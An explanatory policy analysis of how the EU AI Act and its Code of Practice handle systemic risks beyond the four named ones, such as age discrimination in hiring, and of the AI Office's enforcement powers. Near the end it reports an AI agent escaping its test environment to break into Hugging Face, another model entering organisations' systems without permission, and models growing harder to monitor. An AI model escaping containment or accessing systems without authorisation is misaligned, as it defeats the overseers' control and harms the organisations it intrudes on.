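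A published summary must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms. This rule is hard to apply to risks that a company has rejected. Once it has decided that discrimination is not systemic, it sees no systemic risk there that publication could help to mitigate. Critics could reply that outside scrutiny is part of assessing the risk properly. Their argument is strongest when other companies have to act on the information, for example when the supplier of a hiring tool needs to know whether anyone has tested the underlying model for age bias. But the signatory first decides what is necessary to publish.

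A company's silence about rejected risks is therefore weak evidence that it considered none. It may have examined 50 risks, rejected them all for good reasons and sent the results to the AI Office without publishing them. Silence about an *accepted* fifth risk is somewhat more informative, because the company's Framework would have to contain criteria for judging that risk, and even a summary would probably mention them. This inference is also uncertain, because a company can publish one document and send the AI Office another.

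California's law requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a framework on catastrophic risks, as Anthropic explains. The EU's rules cover a much wider range of harms but require less publication. A company can therefore meet its main publication duty in California without discussing discrimination or privacy, and EU law puts little pressure on it to publish anything about them.

Anthropic seems comfortable with the narrower approach. When it announced that it would sign the Code, it mentioned assessing catastrophic risks, particularly from CBRN weapons. In a June 2026 policy proposal, it recommends that developers test for "a defined set of catastrophic risks" (Anthropic, 2026). A closed list is easier to enforce and compare across companies, but it would remove the Code's main way of finding harms that the drafters did not name.

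### What a full entry could contain

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives signatories a template to adapt. The imaginary company in it always selects the four named risks and then reviews others, such as risks to critical infrastructure, freedom of expression and economic security, and concentration of power. The company promises to publish "the specific risks considered and reasons for including or excluding them" in its model cards, which is more than the Code expressly requires.

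METR also advises companies to define risk tiers for every selected risk, "not just the four key risks". Its entry for cyber offence shows how much detail this involves. The right-hand column below is an invented entry for age discrimination in hiring. It follows the same form but uses a different kind of limit, because capability tiers would not suit that risk.

| Part of the entry | METR's example for cyber offence | Invented entry for age discrimination |
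|---|---|---|
| Reason for selection | Always selected | Advanced models share the same bias, and recruitment tools spread it across the Union |
| Scenario | Attacks on several substations cut power for over a week | Thousands of employers reject the same older applicants |
| Limit | The model solves, half the time, problems that take a typical expert eight hours | Older applicants' interview rate is over 0.5 percentage points below that of equally qualified younger ones |
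| Test | Sets of offensive cyber challenges | Matched job applications in ten EU languages |
| Response at the limit | Identity checks for users, monitoring and filters | Retraining, and no use in recruitment until the gap is smaller |
| Forecast | Probable dates for passing the next tier | Not required, because the entry has no tiers |

A company would need only a paragraph to explain why it rejected a risk. For privacy, it could report how often its model revealed personal data, compare that rate with those of earlier models, and name the part of the legal definition that the risk did not meet. It could also commit to reassessing the risk if, for example, the rate doubled or a hospital chain began to use the model.

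METR's example has no official status. In the November 2025 version, METR dropped the examples of further risks and added the ability to spread along the value chain as a criterion for selecting them. This brings the test closer to Article 3(65). METR also said the document was not what it would recommend if no regulation required it. But the example makes it hard for a large developer to argue that describing its search in public is impractical.

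### The incentives on providers

A signatory that identifies a further risk must meet all the testing, mitigation and reporting duties. If it rejects the risk, it mainly has to explain how it searched. Under Measure 3.5, a signatory must also normally give independent evaluators free access to the model for each identified risk, including the version with the fewest safeguards against that risk. It usually cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Naming discrimination as a systemic risk would therefore make it easier for outsiders to test for it and publish embarrassing results.

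The first company to name a further risk might also put itself at a disadvantage. If it stated that its model might discriminate across the Union, journalists and claimants' lawyers could quote the statement, while a competitor with the same problem had published nothing. This is a reason to expect caution, not evidence that any signatory has rejected a risk in bad faith. A company may also sincerely think that a short list lets its safety staff concentrate on the most serious dangers.

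The Code's glossary could reinforce that caution, because it defines "best practice" as the methods that providers of these models accept as best. If no provider sets a limit for discrimination, each can argue that it has not fallen behind the others. But the Code weakens that argument by requiring a "state-of-the-art" Framework, which must go beyond best practice. A good entry from one signatory would weaken it further, since the AI Office could then ask the others why they had none.

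Companies also have reasons to name further systemic risks. Carelessly rejecting a risk can lead to a fine, and a public scandal may cost more than the tests. The extra testing may also add little expense for companies that already check their models for bias, child abuse material or effects on users' wellbeing. For them, the larger drawback of naming another systemic risk is having to commit in advance to keeping the model off the market if it gets a certain result.

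## What the AI Office can do about risks outside the four

A signatory can reject a risk outside the four named risks without anyone's approval, but the AI Office can later question the decision, test the model and prepare a fine. Under Article 88 of the Act, only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, and it does so through the AI Office, as JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains. The Office's powers concern compliance with the Act or systemic risk in general, not just the risks on the Code's list, so it can use them for discrimination or accidents as well as for cyber-attacks.

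### Information and guidance

The AI Office's mildest option is to share information about a risk. When a signatory lists candidate risks in the open search, it must take account of relevant information that the Office or the scientific panel has published or sent to it. The Office could, for example, circulate the finding that post-training made models less likely to choose older job applicants. Signatories could still decide that the risk is not systemic, but they could no longer claim to be unaware of it.

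Guidance has more force because signatories must read the Code together with the Office's guidance on the Act. The Office could explain whether a bias that all leading models share is "specific to high-impact capabilities", or what evidence would show a significant impact on the Union market. Companies that have not signed would also learn how the Commission understands the definition, though the Court of Justice could disagree.

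In December 2024 the Office suggested that lists of systemic risks might belong in guidelines. Two years later, there is still no public guidance on which harms outside the four count as systemic. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 mainly explain which models and companies the rules cover.

### Requests for information

*Article 91*, in its current text, lets the European Commission ask a provider for the documents it has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and for any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify what it wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the request is sent.

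Under Article 91, the Commission can request information without suspecting a breach or showing that a risk is systemic. For example, it can ask why a signatory rejected privacy or large-scale accidents as systemic risks. But it probably cannot use Article 91 to make a company run new tests. A company that never tested for age bias can truthfully reply that it has no results, though that reply would be useful evidence that its search for risks was weak.

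The Office can also learn about problems from outsiders. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a channel for companies that build on other companies' models. 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that any person or organisation can use the complaint tool for suspected breaches of rules that the Office alone supervises. A recruitment software company could demonstrate a pattern by comparing results across its customers, which a rejected job applicant could hardly do from one case.

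### Alerts from the scientific panel

The European Commission appoints the scientific panel's 60 independent experts for renewable 24-month terms. Most work at universities. Three of them, Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung, were among the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Safety and Security chapter.

Under Article 90, the panel can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level. The panel must set out the facts and its reasons. This condition does not use the word "systemic", so the experts would not have to decide what "specific to high-impact capabilities" means before warning about a risk such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The Commission may then use its investigative powers but does not have to. There is no public record of an alert so far.

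The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider. It has to justify the request, and the information must be necessary and proportionate for the panel's tasks.

### Evaluations of a model

Article 92 lets the Office itself test a model for two purposes, after consulting the AI Board. It can check whether the provider complies with the Act if the answers to an information request were not enough. It can also investigate systemic risks at Union level, particularly after an alert from the panel.

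The Commission can demand access to a model through its API or other technical means, including access to source code. It can also appoint independent experts to do the testing, which a recital quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* describes as a way to draw on outside expertise. Such experts matter most for risks beyond the four, because an office with many cybersecurity specialists may have few people who can test a model for discrimination in Hungarian job applications.

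### Required measures, up to a recall

Under Article 93, the Commission can "request" three kinds of measures, but the word is milder than the power, since a company that ignores the request risks a fine. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 93*, treats the three differently:

- **(a)** Measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU.
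- **(b)** Measures to mitigate a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level".
- **(c)** Restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

Point (a) does not cover Article 55, which contains the duty to assess systemic risks. The Office therefore has no obvious power to make a company repeat an assessment because its reasons for rejecting a risk are poor. It would have to evaluate the model and use point (b), or begin proceedings for a fine.

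Point (c) sets no condition of its own, so as written, the Commission needs less evidence to recall a model than to ask for a better filter. In practice, it could not recall a model on suspicion alone, because all three measures must be "necessary and appropriate" and EU law requires them to be proportionate. The product-safety rules that Article 94 applies to these providers also normally give a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority acts.

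A provider can avoid a dispute by offering commitments during a structured dialogue. The Commission can then make the commitments binding and close the matter. This may be the most practical outcome for a risk outside the four. A company could promise to test every new model for age bias, for example, without a court first deciding whether age bias is a systemic risk. But Article 93(3) covers commitments that address "a systemic risk at Union level", so a cautious company may not want to offer one, since that could look like admitting the risk is systemic.

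### Fines

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

A provider risks a fine if it intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

- breaks the Act's rules on general-purpose models
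- fails to answer a request for information, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer
- refuses access for an evaluation
- ignores a measure under Article 93

The Commission can fine a company for failing to assess a risk under Article 55 only if it establishes that the risk was systemic. It does not have to establish this for fines over misleading answers or refusing access. The company can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

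### A risk dismissed in two sentences

Suppose recruitment tools across the EU use a signatory's model, and the signatory writes only this about hiring in its Model Report: "Older models are also biased, so discrimination in recruitment is not specific to high-impact capabilities. We do not consider it a systemic risk."

The Office could begin by asking the company for the records behind those sentences. It could ask which tests the company ran, in which languages and for which groups, how the results compared with those of older models, and how many recruitment companies use the model. The company might reply that it relied on American studies of race and sex and ran no tests on age.

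That reply leaves the Office without the information it needs, so it could evaluate the model. Its testers could write applications that differ only in the applicant's apparent age and count how often the model recommends an interview. They would need many applications to detect a small bias. If the model recommends about half of all applicants, 10,000 applications per age group would leave a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, and 100,000 per group would reduce it to about 0.4 points. A model can process that many applications quickly, so writing realistic ones in many languages would be harder than running the test.

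Suppose the tests find that older applicants' interview rate is 1.5 points lower with the new model and 0.4 points lower with the company's model from two years earlier. This would be good evidence that the risk is significantly higher in the more advanced model. Since the recruitment tools screen applicants across the EU, the Office would have a reasonable case for "serious and substantiated concern", and the Commission could ask the company to retrain the model, warn its customers or stop offering it for recruitment until the gap is smaller.

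A fine for breaching Article 55 would be harder to justify. The Commission would have to show that the risk met the whole definition, including its impact on the Union market, and not just that it caused concern. It would also have to show that the company had failed, at least negligently, to assess or mitigate the risk. A two-sentence risk assessment with no tests behind it would be strong evidence of negligence. The company would be most likely to appeal on the market condition, because the Court has not yet interpreted it.

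If the company had falsely claimed to have run tests on age, the Commission's task would be much easier, because it could fine the company for the false answer alone.

### How the list itself could change

The Office could also try to have a risk added to the four, so that signatories would have to assess it regardless of their own view of it.

| Route | Who decides | Who would have to follow it | Main obstacle |
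|---|---|---|---|
| Revised Code | Those who revise the text, with the AI Office coordinating; the Commission then assesses its adequacy | Companies that sign it | A company can refuse to sign |
| Common rules | The Commission, by implementing act | Every provider | The AI Office must first find the Code inadequate |
| Harmonised standard | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | Nobody, but companies that follow it gain a presumption of conformity | Standards take years to write |

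The AI Office is most likely to address risks outside the four by revising the Code. The Office is expected to review the Code at least every two years, so by the summer of 2027, and it can propose updates sooner if new risks emerge. The Commission has not announced a review of the four named risks.

The Code's revisers will have better evidence than the original drafters, because the Office will by then have received Model Reports and incident reports from many companies. But they will have no agreed test for adding a fifth risk. The original drafters published criteria for choosing the named risks in December 2024 and deleted the practical ones three months later. Unless the Office restores similar criteria, the next revision could repeat the argument between groups that want risks to rights on the list and companies that want a shorter list.

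Common rules would require an awkward change of position, because the Commission and the AI Board found the Code adequate in August 2025. The Office could justify the change more easily if several signatories had rejected the same risk and it had then caused serious harm.

### What the Office has done since August 2026

According to Mätzler, the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, within a month of gaining its new powers, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said some developers of the "most advanced" models had received requests, but did not name them. The Commission asked these developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside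 evaluators, how they respond to safety advice from outsiders and how they monitor a model's use after release. It also asked more than 30 companies about copyright.

The Office then turned to two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model entered the systems of three other organisations without permission. According to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the two developers had volunteered documents, but the Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests. The scientific panel contributed questions to these requests, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published in November. Uuk notes that the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to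 monitor.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in KIberblick, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal proceedings against the two companies could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has not announced any fine or required measure under the rules for general-purpose models.

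None of the reported questions is about why a company rejected a risk outside the four. Answers to the questions about outside evaluators and the monitoring of use could still provide evidence on such risks, because both topics apply to any harm.

The two cases may also settle how much power the Office has over a company's internal research. Lawyers told reporters that the Act's research exemption covers testing, while Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as failures of risk assessment during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Office would have little power over the risk from accelerated AI research, since a company can create that risk with models it has not released. Article 55(1)(b) refers to development, which favours the Commission. But the article's duties fall on providers of models that are on the market or about to be, so they apply less clearly to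 a model that is only used internally.

### New powers and few staff

The July 2026 amendments extended the Office's supervision of AI systems but left unchanged its powers to request information and measures under Articles 91 and 93. With some exceptions, the Office now supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI inside the largest online platforms and search engines. It can therefore examine both a chatbot and the model underneath it, which would help with a risk like emotional dependence. The duty to assess systemic risks still applies only to the model.

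The wider remit also means more work. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, the Office had more than 140 staff in June 2026, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. If the duties on systemic risk apply to 5 to 15 companies, as the drafters of the Code expected, the unit has roughly three to eight people for each. Its staff have to read every Model Report, follow up incidents and prepare any evaluation.

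*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has faced criticism within the EU over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. After the Hugging Face incident, Brando Benifei urged the Office to use its powers more actively. In November The Future Society and other organisations called on EU leaders to enforce the rules fully, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. In their letter, they also asked for more capacity to verify what companies report, because the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations. This concern is stronger for rejected risks, for which the Office may receive only a few sentences to verify.

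### Focus or limit?

Supporters of a short list can argue that it lets a small regulator concentrate on the gravest harms. Forty people trying to examine 50 risks at ten companies would examine none of them well. When every company assesses the same four risks, the regulator can compare their tests and notice when one has done much less. An escaped agent's break-in at Hugging Face in 2026 also supports the drafters' choice. A year earlier, the company had called loss of control closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard.

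The opposing view is that the Office will in practice examine only the four named risks. Every signatory sends it full test results for these risks but only describes how it searched for others, so the Office's staff will tend to work on the risks they have results for. The Office's first requests and the expertise of its safety unit fit this prediction. So does most of the panel's initial work, which covers evaluation methods and all four named risks.

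The one clear exception is the panel's work on "socio-technical risks", which the Commission pairs with harmful manipulation but does not define. The term usually refers to harms that arise from how people and institutions use a technology, so it could include discrimination or dependence. The AI Act Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, has also discussed AI companions as a possible topic for its advice, according to Uuk's November newsletter.

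The second view describes the Office's first four months better, but two serious incidents dominated those months, and any regulator would have dealt with them first. The Office can focus on the four named risks and still look into others. Once a year, it could choose one risk that several signatories have rejected and send each of them the same questions about it. Reviewing answers from ten companies would take far less work than evaluating a single model, and the Office could use the weakest answer to decide where to test.
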